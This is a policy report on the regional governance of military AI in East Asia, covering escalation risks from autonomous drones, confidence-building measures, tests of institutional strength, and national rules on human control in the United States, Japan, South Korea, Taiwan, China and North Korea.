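# Regional governance of military AI in East Asia and the strength of its institutions

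## What is military AI, and what would it mean to govern it in East Asia?

Military artificial intelligence, or military AI, is software that armed forces use for tasks such as recognising targets, steering uncrewed vehicles, sorting intelligence and advising commanders. Some of the armed forces adopting it fastest are in East Asia, and no regional organisation has authority over how they do so. The region instead has a mix of defence ministers' meetings, military hotlines, rules for ships that meet at sea, national policies, and global declarations that some governments accept and others refuse. Governing military AI there could mean limiting the weapons, limiting what armed forces do with them, or only making each side's machines more predictable to the other, which would require the least of governments.

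There is no universally agreed definition of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), the Secretary-General's summary of views submitted by governments, covers uses in procurement, maintenance and training as well as combat. A program that predicts when a helicopter gearbox will wear out is military AI, but it raises little concern. Three other uses could matter a great deal in a crisis.

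### Three uses of military AI

The most visible military use of AI is in uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. Many of these are remotely controlled, and many carry only cameras. The term "autonomous weapon" covers only weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The US Defense Department has used nearly those words since 2012, and government experts at UN talks in Geneva provisionally settled on a similar description in their draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). An autonomous weapon can also be part of a ship with a large crew. A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan points out that Aegis, the missile-defence system on many American and Japanese warships, has an automatic mode.

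Decision-support systems recommend targets or courses of action to a person, who makes the decision. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, identifies Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to apply machine learning to surveillance imagery, as the most mature example of software that combines data from many sensors. The Sasakawa article rates the escalation risk of decision support as limited because a person always makes the final decision. That seems optimistic, because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias), and an officer who has two minutes and cannot see how the software reached its recommendation may have little choice but to agree.

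The third use is in systems linked to nuclear command, meaning the sensors, computers and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. If a missile rose over the Korean Peninsula today, Ariga writes, the warning would probably pass through automated processing and several data links before it reached anyone who could decide what to do. Software in that chain can be dangerous without launching anything, by raising a false alarm or leaving commanders unsure whether an intruder has corrupted the data. It is also particularly hard to test, because machine learning needs many examples and there are almost none of a nuclear attack. Several governments told the United Nations that they were worried about AI in nuclear command and stressed that people must keep control of the weapons.

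Human control is the requirement that a person makes, or can stop, a decision to use force. Specialists describe a person as "in the loop" when they make the final decision, "on the loop" when the machine acts but they can intervene, and "out of the loop" when the machine acts alone. Governments can endorse human control in good faith and still disagree about which of these arrangements satisfies it.

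### The region and its four flashpoints

In this report, East Asia means China, Japan, the two Koreas, Taiwan and the eleven members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The United States, which has treaty allies in the region, and Russia are outside powers with forces there.

In the Taiwan Strait, China claims self-governing Taiwan and has never renounced using force to take it. On the Korean Peninsula, an armistice stopped the fighting in 1953 but no peace treaty followed, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. Ariga points out that distances in both places are so short that missiles would arrive within minutes. Frequent missile tests and permanently high readiness make officers more likely to mistake an automated alert for the start of a real strike.

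In the East China Sea, Japan administers the Senkaku Islands, which China claims as the Diaoyu. China also claims almost all of the South China Sea, parts of which are claimed by the Philippines, Vietnam and others. Encounters there are frequent and sometimes violent. *China, Philippines clash ahead of ASEAN meeting* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that Chinese and Philippine sailors fought with oars and batons near Second Thomas Shoal in July 2026, and that Philippine officials said one of their sailors had a head injury. On 20 October, according to AsiaOne's *China sends naval forces to monitor US warship near disputed shoal* (2026), the Chinese military announced that it had sent forces to watch an American warship near another shoal, and Taiwan reported a standoff with a Chinese ship further north. The conflict-monitoring group ACLED still considers open war unlikely, but warns in *As South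 China Sea confrontations ramp up* that a death could bring in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines.

### How a small incident could grow

Suppose that two states, A and B, both claim a group of islands. The following incident is invented.

1. A sends an uncrewed vessel to patrol around the islands. Jamming cuts its radio link, and it carries on alone, as its designers intended.
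2. A patrol ship from B's coast guard comes closer to read the markings on the hull. The vessel's software has had few examples of such a ship to learn from, and classifies it as a warship beginning an attack.
3. Within seconds the vessel follows its programming: it turns towards the ship and points a targeting radar at it.
4. B's captain has a minute or two. There is no crew to hail. A's government may have ordered the manoeuvre, the software may have failed, or the boat may not be A's at all, and it may be full of explosives. The captain sinks it. Nobody dies.
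5. At A's headquarters a decision-support system rates a deliberate attack as the likeliest explanation. The officers cannot check, because the vessel's records are on the seabed.
6. A sends a crewed warship to the spot, and B does the same. The next mistake will cost lives.

Speed, misidentification and unclear responsibility each do some of the damage. How realistic is it? The opening has a close counterpart. In June 2026 a Lightfish, a twelve-foot uncrewed boat that costs about $240,000, met a Chinese guided-missile destroyer roughly 105 kilometres off the Philippine island of Luzon, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026). The boat came within several hundred metres. Its owner was a Californian company, Seasats, and not any navy. Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war privatised* dwells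 on that fact, since military doctrine assumes that a state sent whatever turns up beside a warship. Traffic may soon run the other way too: researchers in China have proposed wave-powered uncrewed vessels for law enforcement at sea, as reported by Zhang, in *Can AI-assisted unmanned vessels be Beijing’s answer to South China Sea patrols?*

The Lightfish encounter ended quietly when the destroyer changed course, and the Chinese navy has not fired on any of the company's boats in several such meetings. This is some evidence that crews can handle these encounters, but the boat was slow, small and unarmed. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*, expect harder cases. They note that a flag or a painted name doesn't prove who owns a drone boat, and that sinking one is a much smaller escalation than firing on a crewed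 ship.

That lower step takes the invented incident from its fourth stage to its sixth, and something similar happened in a wargame published in 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation. The game put China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all of them had large numbers of autonomous systems. Japan and the United States exercised around the Senkakus with their ships' missile defences on full automatic, and China only watched. Then China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, China's forces sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed submarine, and China fired missiles at their fleet.

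A single wargame's outcome depends heavily on who plays it, and this one did not measure how probable such a chain of events is. RAND's comparison of force designs may be more useful. Escalation looked least likely when people made the decisions and machines faced the danger, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people faced the danger. The invented incident splits that riskier combination between two sides, since A's machine decides and B's sailors are exposed. Keeping people in charge also had a disadvantage for Japan and the United States in the game, because it let China set the pace.

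Human crews also misread each other, and governments have always had imperfect control of distant forces. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, acknowledges this and gives the example of the Battle of New Orleans, which took place after negotiators had signed the treaty ending the War of 1812. But it argues that a human captain can work from an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and a machine cannot. That difference has narrowed since 2021 because AI models have become far better at following broad instructions, though it may still hold for the simpler software on a cheap patrol boat. Better software also doesn't let a government recall a vessel that is out of radio contact.

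### Races, limits and confidence

State A may have bought its vessels only because its coast guard was short of crews. State B sees that they could carry a camera or a warhead, and buys some of its own. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. It becomes an arms race if the responses continue and each side builds up its forces chiefly because the other does. Whether AI has started an arms race is in dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross states flatly in its *Frequently asked questions* that one is underway. CNAS called such talk overblown in 2021, when military spending on AI was still modest, and compared the trend to the routine adoption of computers. It worried more that fear of falling behind would lead armed forces to skimp on testing, which can happen without a race to build more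 weapons.

Arms control agreements limit the number, type or use of weapons. Confidence-building measures, or CBMs, make military activity easier to foresee or explain, usually without limiting weapons. CNAS lists four kinds: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. The models come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. That agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies without taking any ships out of service. The SALT I accords, which they signed in the same week, limited weapons by freezing the number of missile launchers.

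For A and B, a CBM might mean advance notice that an uncrewed vessel will patrol the islands, a mark on the hull showing how autonomous it is (a CNAS suggestion), or a telephone line for B's officers to ask what it is doing. Arms control would forbid A from arming the vessel or letting it choose targets. CBMs are easier to agree on because they carry less risk. If B cheats on a notification rule, A has lost little by keeping it, but if A has given up a weapon and B has not, A may be in serious trouble. However, CBMs leave the vessels in place and both sides free to buy more. Some rules can be hard to classify. For example, a rule keeping armed drones away from an island restricts both an operation and the use of a weapon.

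Agreements of either kind usually start as dialogue, which diplomats classify by who takes part. Track 1 is official dialogue between governments, such as the annual meeting of ASEAN's defence ministers (the ADMM) and its enlarged form with eight partners (the ADMM-Plus). Track 1.5 brings together experts and officials who attend in a private capacity. Track 2 is for experts alone. Because unofficial participants cannot commit their governments, they can explore ideas freely but cannot put them into effect. Their main value may come later, if some of them enter government.

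### Five tests of an institution

Many institutions exist without restraining anyone. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) is a good starting point for judging how strong an institution is. It describes international rules along three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds states. Precision means that it defines unambiguously what they must or must not do. Delegation means that a third party has authority to interpret or apply the rule, settle disputes or, in some cases, make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which formally established confidence-building measures (CBMs) in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly not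 binding.

Two further questions, about membership and about performance under strain, complete the set.

| Test | Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Are the rivals members? | Both sides of a dispute belong | Only allies belong |
| Obligation | Is it binding? | A treaty in force | A text that disclaims legal effect |
| Precision | Is it precise? | An outsider could tell whether a ship broke the rule | "Act responsibly" |
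| Delegation | Does anyone check compliance? | Independent inspectors or a court | A forum for discussion |
| Strain | Has it worked under strain? | Rivals kept to it in a crisis | They ignored or suspended it |

Precision matters more in international rules than in domestic law. A domestic court can give meaning to a vague phrase such as "due care", but most international rules have no court behind them, so the governments they are meant to restrain end up interpreting them. States can still check each other's compliance when a treaty scores low on delegation. Abbott and colleagues give the American–Soviet arms treaties a low score because no third party had much authority, yet the two governments watched each other closely. Such mutual checking is weaker than independent inspection but much better than no checking.

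Membership is on the list because a rule can score highly on all three original dimensions and still bind the wrong states. Japan, South Korea and the United States have shared warnings of North Korean missiles in real time since December 2023, but this does not restrain North Korea or China, however well it works. The ADMM-Plus includes China and the United States but not North Korea. North Korea belongs to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum led by foreign ministries, and Taiwan belongs to neither body.

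The test of strain covers compliance, which Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition so that researchers could ask separately whether legal form changes behaviour. It may not, since most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, which is when restraint would matter most. Softer rules sometimes work better than they appear to. When Chinese and Indian troops clashed in the Himalayas in 2020, the two countries' border confidence-building measures failed to prevent the fighting, but both sides mostly kept to an understanding against using firearms, and CNAS thinks this probably saved lives.

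Governments should not always aim for a high score. Abbott and colleagues do not rank hard law above soft law, because a loose arrangement may be the only kind that suspicious states will join, and some loose arrangements become stricter over time. For example, the effort to protect the ozone layer began in 1985 with a binding convention written in mostly general language, and the far more precise Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

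## What are the region's armed forces building, and what limits do they set themselves?

A government can restrict its own armed forces' use of AI without waiting for its rivals to agree, but in 2022 hardly any government in East Asia had done so. Teeratanabodee (2022), in *Military AI Governance in East Asia*, found that China, Japan and South Korea were all pursuing military AI while their rules for AI dealt almost entirely with civilian life. A Japanese government report on AI governance from January 2022 left out defence. South Korea had a set of AI ethics principles, but nothing applied them to the robots with machine guns on its border.

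### The United States

The United States is an outside power, but its directive on autonomous weapons is the oldest national policy of its kind, and Japan's newer rules share some of the directive's wording. The United States also has roughly 55,000 troops in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, and its plans for the Pacific rely increasingly on cheap uncrewed weapons. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of these weapons within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the deadline.

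The next attempt is a reorganisation, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would create an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to take charge of the services' scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November confirmed the command's mission and set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to reach initial capability. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the officials who signed the memo said that the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

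The main American rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department last updated it in January 2023. The directive covers weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

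The directive makes autonomous weapons harder to get approved by requiring senior officials to review a proposed weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. It does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does one or the other. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in department policy, and the revision kept the same basic approach.

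The exceptions to senior review are wide. A weapon that defends a crewed ship or a base against a sudden attack can skip the review if an operator supervises it, which covers most Aegis-type missile defence. Weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment can also skip it. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and the Pentagon would presumably see a war over Taiwan that way. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having procedures, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems.

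The directive binds everyone in the department, but it is not a statute, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update through a memorandum known as NSPM-11, which gave the secretary 90 days to issue it, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The update was still pending in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one, and it is unclear how long its terms will last.

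A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect American troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The mention of allies matters in East Asia because Japanese and South Korean crews would be operating alongside whatever the Pentagon fielded.

CSIS and Just Security, a law and policy journal, also disagree about definitions. CSIS wants the department to treat the whole "kill chain", the linked software and sensors used to find and strike a target, as a weapon system. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to an overhaul, arguing that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The CSIS proposal would probably make more difference, because the senior review might then cover decision-support systems such as Project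 Maven. At present such a system can shape hundreds of strikes without counting as an autonomous weapon, since a person approves each target.

Congress may write some of this into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal duty. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft also gives the phrase the specific content it has always lacked. Operators would need a way to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. Each system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records would have helped the officers in the invented island incident if the vessel had transmitted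 them before it sank.

The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft would not. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to make full use of them. Congress had not finished the draft bill in early December 2026, so none of these requirements was law.

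Rules also need people to carry them out, and the American record on this is poor. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. Of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, officials said, they were busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon has also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of its operational testing office, which the Senate draft would make responsible for checking that autonomous systems work against an adaptive enemy.

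### Japan

Japan has changed more than any other state in the region since 2022. Its Self-Defense Forces have been short of recruits for years, and defence officials present AI partly as a way to cope with a shrinking population. Yamaguchi (2026) dates the defence ministry's first AI efforts to the mid-2010s but finds that they gained momentum only with two documents, an AI strategy in July 2024 and a guideline for developers in June 2025.

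The 2024 strategy (also translated as a "basic policy") lists seven priority areas, including target detection, intelligence analysis, command and control, uncrewed vehicles, logistics and office work. RSIS (2025), a Singapore institute, expected a new defence research institute modelled on the Pentagon's innovation agencies to speed adoption by bringing in ideas from outside the ministry. The projects under way are fairly modest. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists an uncrewed combat-support vessel (in development from 2024 to 2030), AI for uncrewed aircraft (2022 to 2027), and a system of ground vehicles (2025 to 2027) that would carry supplies and wounded soldiers and also destroy enemy ground robots.

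Gen Nakatani, then Japan's defence minister, announced the Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) on 6 June 2025 (Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). The guideline sets out how a project gets from an idea to a finished prototype.

1. The ministry classifies the system. If the AI's output does not affect any function with destructive capability, the system is low-risk and needs only basic risk management. Everything else goes on to the next step.
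2. A legal and policy review takes place while the system is still a concept. The reviewers, who include legal experts and the offices in charge, look at what it is supposed to do and how the forces would use it. It must be usable in accordance with international and domestic law (Requirement A-1). It also must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement (Requirement A-2).
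3. If the system fails, the ministry cancels the project. If it passes, it becomes a high-risk system, which means that the ministry permits it and watches it more closely.
4. A technical review then tests the prototype against seven requirements. An operator must be able to control the system and understand it well enough not to rely on it too much. Developers must look for bias in the training data, document how they built the system, and test its reliability. There must be safeguards against serious malfunction, and the design must allow lawful use.
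5. The ministry repeats the checks at milestones until research and development ends.

Suppose a company is developing software to recognise ships from an uncrewed boat. If the boat only sends pictures to a headquarters, the project would probably be low-risk. If the software's output also steers a missile on the boat, the project has to pass the legal and policy review, and the company would have to show, among other things, how an operator could intervene.

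This is unusually concrete for a defence ministry. An outsider could, in principle, tell whether a project had gone through the steps, which makes them much more useful than an instruction to "act responsibly". The power to cancel is also valuable because it applies before the ministry has spent much money on a design or become attached to it.

A-2 in Japan's guideline on AI weapons rules out lethal weapons that work *completely* without human involvement, lack an appropriate level of human judgment, and cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. This is narrower than the account in The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*, which drew on Japanese newspapers and described a refusal to develop weapons in which AI selects and engages targets without human intervention. A commander who decides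 when and where to release a weapon is arguably involved, even if the weapon then finds its own targets. Whether such a weapon would pass depends on how ministry officials interpret A-2. The guideline also describes A-2 as Japan's current policy stance, which the ministry will consider revising if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan finds convincing.

The larger gaps are in its scope. The guideline is a ministry document, not a law, and it covers research and development, mainly of prototypes. It does not govern how the Self-Defense Forces use a system after they receive it. It defines AI as machine learning, so it excludes older missile-defence systems that follow fixed rules, however automatic they are. It also does not seem to cover weapons that Japan buys abroad. This could soon matter a lot, because the ministry is planning SHIELD, a coastal-defence network with large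 numbers of air, surface and underwater drones, and in late 2025 it expected to import most of the first ones to save time.

The Japan Times identified two further weaknesses. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which makes objectivity hard to guarantee, and the screening depends on how much companies disclose about AI data they consider proprietary. The review structure includes outside AI experts, but it falls well short of an independent regulator.

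The risk classes measure the damage a machine can do by itself, which is a more basic problem for a region worried about escalation. The unarmed patrol vessel in the hypothetical incident would presumably count as low-risk, although its behaviour started a crisis.

Pressure on Japan to adopt military AI is growing. Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports on an analysis of the American war with Iran that Japan's defense ministry published in September 2026. The ministry concluded that the US military was making decisions faster by using AI to select targets and means of attack. One official warned that working with American forces would be difficult if the Self-Defense Forces could not keep up. The ministry wants to make maximum use of AI and keep humans involved. These aims are compatible when people have time to think, but Japan will have less time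 if it has to match the pace of American targeting software.

Japan is also revising its three main security documents (the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program), all from December 2022. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi told *Nikkei* in May 2026 that the new versions would explicitly include the use of AI by the Self-Defense Forces, according to Washinmura's *Japanese Government to Explicitly Include AI Use in Self-Defense Forces* (2026). He cited the need for fast decisions. The government expected to finish the revision by the end of the year. If the documents also contain a commitment on human control, that commitment will have more political weight than the 2025 guideline and could cover operations as well as development.

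### South Korea

South Korea has an even more pressing shortage of soldiers. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to some 450,000 in 2025, and they face a much larger North Korean army across the border. Defense Innovation 4.0, a plan the defence ministry released in March 2023, makes AI central to the response. Under the plan, the forces would move from remotely controlled systems to semi-autonomous and finally autonomous ones. In April 2024 the ministry opened a Defence AI Centre within the Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons laboratory.

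South Korea began developing military AI early. Teeratanabodee describes a sentry robot, in development since 2006, that carries a machine gun and could reportedly act autonomously. The military installed several along the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea. The manufacturer has maintained that a person should decide whether to shoot, so the robot is perhaps best understood as a weapon that could be autonomous if somebody changed a setting. Such weapons would be hard to inspect, because a visitor could examine the gun and cameras closely without learning which setting was on. Newer projects include an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, which Korean Air unveiled in February 2025, and a combat system with AI-equipped drones that the army intends to complete by 2040.

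South Korea has one of the world's most comprehensive laws on civilian AI. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 exempts AI whose only purpose is national defence or national security, in categories that a presidential decree defines. A targeting system built only for the army is therefore exempt, but a company that sells the same model to hospitals and to the army still has duties under the law for the civilian version.

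Exemptions like this are common, and the European Union's AI Act has one too. They are reasonable in some ways, since civilian regulators are poorly placed to assess a missile and transparency rules could reveal secrets. The usual assumption is that the defence ministry will write its own rules. As far as is publicly known, South Korea's ministry has not adopted anything on human control as detailed as Japan's guideline. The South Korean government has been far more active abroad, where it helped to lead an international process on responsible military AI. In 2022 the country's AI rules didn't mention the armed forces, a gap that Teeratanabodee identified. In 2026 the law deliberately excludes them, making that gap official policy even though the country intends to field autonomous systems.

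### Taiwan

Taiwan is preparing for an invasion by China, its much larger neighbour, and wants cheap weapons in very large numbers. In July 2025 its defence ministry announced that it would buy nearly 50,000 domestically made drones, without Chinese parts, by the end of 2027. That November, President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget that included about 200,000 drones. Taiwan also buys American weapons. The first Altius-600M drones, which circle over an area before diving on a target, arrived in August 2025.

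Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, an older drone from the state's weapons institute, shows how rules on military AI can miss autonomous weapons. The drone loiters until it detects the emissions of an enemy radar, then dives on the source. It counts as an autonomous weapon even though it does this without machine learning. Japan's guideline would not cover it because the guideline defines AI as machine learning.

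Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025, and it came into force the following month. The act sets general principles, including human autonomy, safety and accountability, and leaves ministries to work out the details. It contains no rules for weapons, and Taiwan's defence ministry is not known to have published a rule on human control. Taiwan faces little outside pressure to write one. It is not a member of the United Nations and cannot take part in its weapons talks, and its main supplier, the United States, is more interested in how quickly Taiwan can arm. Taiwan's military also has a stronger reason than most to let machines act alone, because in a blockade or an invasion, drones that depend on a radio link to an operator might be the first to become useless under Chinese jamming.

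### China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects war to become "intelligentized", with AI taking over much of the work of sensing, deciding and coordinating attacks. In its account, this stage follows mechanised war and then "informationized" war, in which networks and precision weapons dominate. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized war as on the horizon. In October 2022 the Communist Party's national congress called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities, and the party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan kept intelligentization among the PLA's goals.

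At a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed systems for almost every environment, including the GJ-11, a stealthy attack aircraft, and the AJX002, an underwater vehicle the size of a small submarine. Parades are weak evidence about AI because spectators can't see the software. Teeratanabodee noted in 2022 that some Chinese systems reportedly had a degree of autonomy, and outsiders still find it hard to be more exact. The underwater vehicle probably has to be fairly autonomous whatever the PLA's doctrine, because radio hardly penetrates seawater.

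China's statements on limits to military AI are easier to find than its rules. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on the subject to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Teeratanabodee called it Beijing's first step towards regulating military AI, since earlier texts, such as the science ministry's ethical norms of October 2021, had dealt with civilian uses. In the paper, China called on states, and major powers in particular, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also called for weapons to remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. The government's white paper on arms control of 27 November 2025 largely restated these positions and is China's most authoritative recent text on them.

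Neither document is binding, and neither defines human control. An earlier Chinese paper for the UN talks, from July 2022, suggests how narrow the limits might be. It described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by themselves beyond what people expected. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, adding an off switch makes it acceptable, and few armed forces would want a weapon without one.

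The PLA may well have classified limits on autonomous weapons, since a party that insists on absolute command of its army has reason to distrust weapons that act on their own. Chinese military writers have also published concerns about unreliable systems and loss of control. But the PLA has published nothing comparable to US Directive 3000.09, so foreign governments can't tell which officer must approve a new autonomous weapon, or whether anyone must. The main change since 2022 is that China repeats its position to other governments more often and at a higher level. The white paper provides almost no evidence of how a Chinese drone would behave near the Senkakus.

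### North Korea

North Korea has shown attack drones that it describes as equipped with AI. In March 2025 state media reported that leader Kim Jong Un had watched tests of them and said that uncrewed systems and AI should have top priority in modernising the armed forces. Kim attended another drone test that September and again called for faster work on AI. The evidence is almost entirely photographs and official reports, which can show that a drone hit something but not whether software recognised the target or an operator steered the drone there. The claim is plausible because simple image recognition is now cheap and widely available. North Korea can also draw on recent experience from Russia, whose war against Ukraine its troops joined in 2024.

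North Korea has no known rule on human control of such weapons. The nearest relevant text is a September 2022 law on nuclear forces, which gives Kim sole command over nuclear weapons. But if an attack endangers the command and control system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

The law does not mention AI, and "automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to launch if they lose contact with Pyongyang. That would still be dangerous, because a person or a machine has to judge whether the command system is under attack, and a mistake could be catastrophic. The law is also meant to deter attempts to kill Kim, and it deters better if outsiders believe that retaliation is certain. North Korea therefore has a reason to leave them unsure whether a human could stop a launch.

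### The rules compared with 2022

Of the three countries in Teeratanabodee's article, only Japan has since published a working procedure for military AI. The article suggested that common standards would make it easier to cooperate with like-minded countries, and this appears to have partly motivated Japan. The Japanese guideline maps its technical requirements onto the ethical principles of several other countries, and it presents predictability for industry as a way to promote the use of AI. Such rules help armed forces adopt AI as well as restrain them, which may be why Japan wrote them and why the US Senate committee could both endorse and regulate autonomous weapons in the same bill.

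These rules give neighbouring states limited reassurance, because each government can change its own rules alone, as the order to rewrite the American directive shows, and no foreign government can check whether the forces follow them. The published procedures at least give other states something specific to ask about.

| State | Main text on human control | Legal force | Exceptions and gaps | Status in early December 2026 |
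|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2012, last known revision January 2023) | Binds the Defense Department; not a statute | No senior review for supervised defensive systems; waiver for urgent need; cyber weapons outside | Update due since 3 September; no new public text known; Senate draft not yet law |
| Japan | Guideline on AI in defence research and development (June 2025) | Ministry guideline | Does not cover operations or AI without machine learning, nor apparently imports; ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons open to revision | In use; three security documents due for revision by the end of the year |
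| South Korea | No detailed public rule known | None for weapons | AI Basic Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security | Act in force since 22 January 2026 |
| Taiwan | No public rule known | AI Basic Act sets general principles | No regime for weapons | Act in force since January 2026 |
| China | Position paper (December 2021); arms control white paper (November 2025) | Policy statements, not binding | "Human control" undefined; no public PLA procedure known | White paper is the latest major text known |
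| North Korea | None known | None | Nuclear law of September 2022 provides for automatic retaliation | No repeal of that provision known |

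## Why does East Asia have no security organisation of its own?

Even with national rules, a Japanese admiral has to guess how a Chinese drone will behave. The obvious remedy is a regional organisation where governments could question each other and agree on common rules. It would need the rival states as members, a secretariat (a permanent staff to continue work between meetings) and a mandate over military affairs. Northeast Asia, where most of the heavily armed rivals are, has never had a body with all three. ASEAN's forums bring many of the rivals together, but Southeast Asian governments lead them.

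| Arrangement | Members | Secretariat | Military affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-Party Talks (2003–2008) | China, Japan, both Koreas, Russia, United States | None | North Korea's nuclear weapons; one working group on wider security |
| Northeast Asia Peace and Cooperation Initiative (2013–2017) | No fixed membership; South Korea invited its neighbours | None | Deliberately left for later |
| China–Japan–South Korea cooperation (since 1999) | The three states | In Seoul since 2011 | No regular defence talks known |
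| US–Japan–South Korea cooperation | The United States and two allies | Since 2024 | Central |

Most scholarship on this gap addresses why Asia has no NATO, which is a slightly different question. NATO is an alliance against outside enemies. An Asian version would have aligned Japan, South Korea and Taiwan against China and North Korea, so it would have excluded part of the region from the start. The debate still matters here because the region's alliances came first and shaped which governments could talk to each other.

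### Why the American alliances are separate

The United States signed a defence treaty with Japan in September 1951, with South Korea in October 1953 and with Taiwan in December 1954. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, called these allies "spokes on a wheel", and "hub and spokes" has been the usual name for the system ever since.

*Powerplay* (Cha 2009) argues that the United States signed separate treaties with its East Asian allies to control them. Washington wanted to contain the Soviet Union, but it also feared that Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan, both fiercely anticommunist dictators, might start a war to strengthen themselves at home and drag the United States into a larger one. American officials also believed that if one small country fell to communism, others would follow, so they found it hard to abandon even a reckless ally.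 Separate treaties gave Washington the most leverage, because allies that dealt with it one at a time could not easily combine against it.

The United States was also far stronger than everyone else in Europe, yet it accepted a collective alliance there, which a wish for control does not explain. Hemmer and Katzenstein, in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), attribute the difference partly to collective identity. American officials saw West Europeans as members of their own community whom they could trust with a say in a joint institution, but saw Asians as alien and in important ways inferior.

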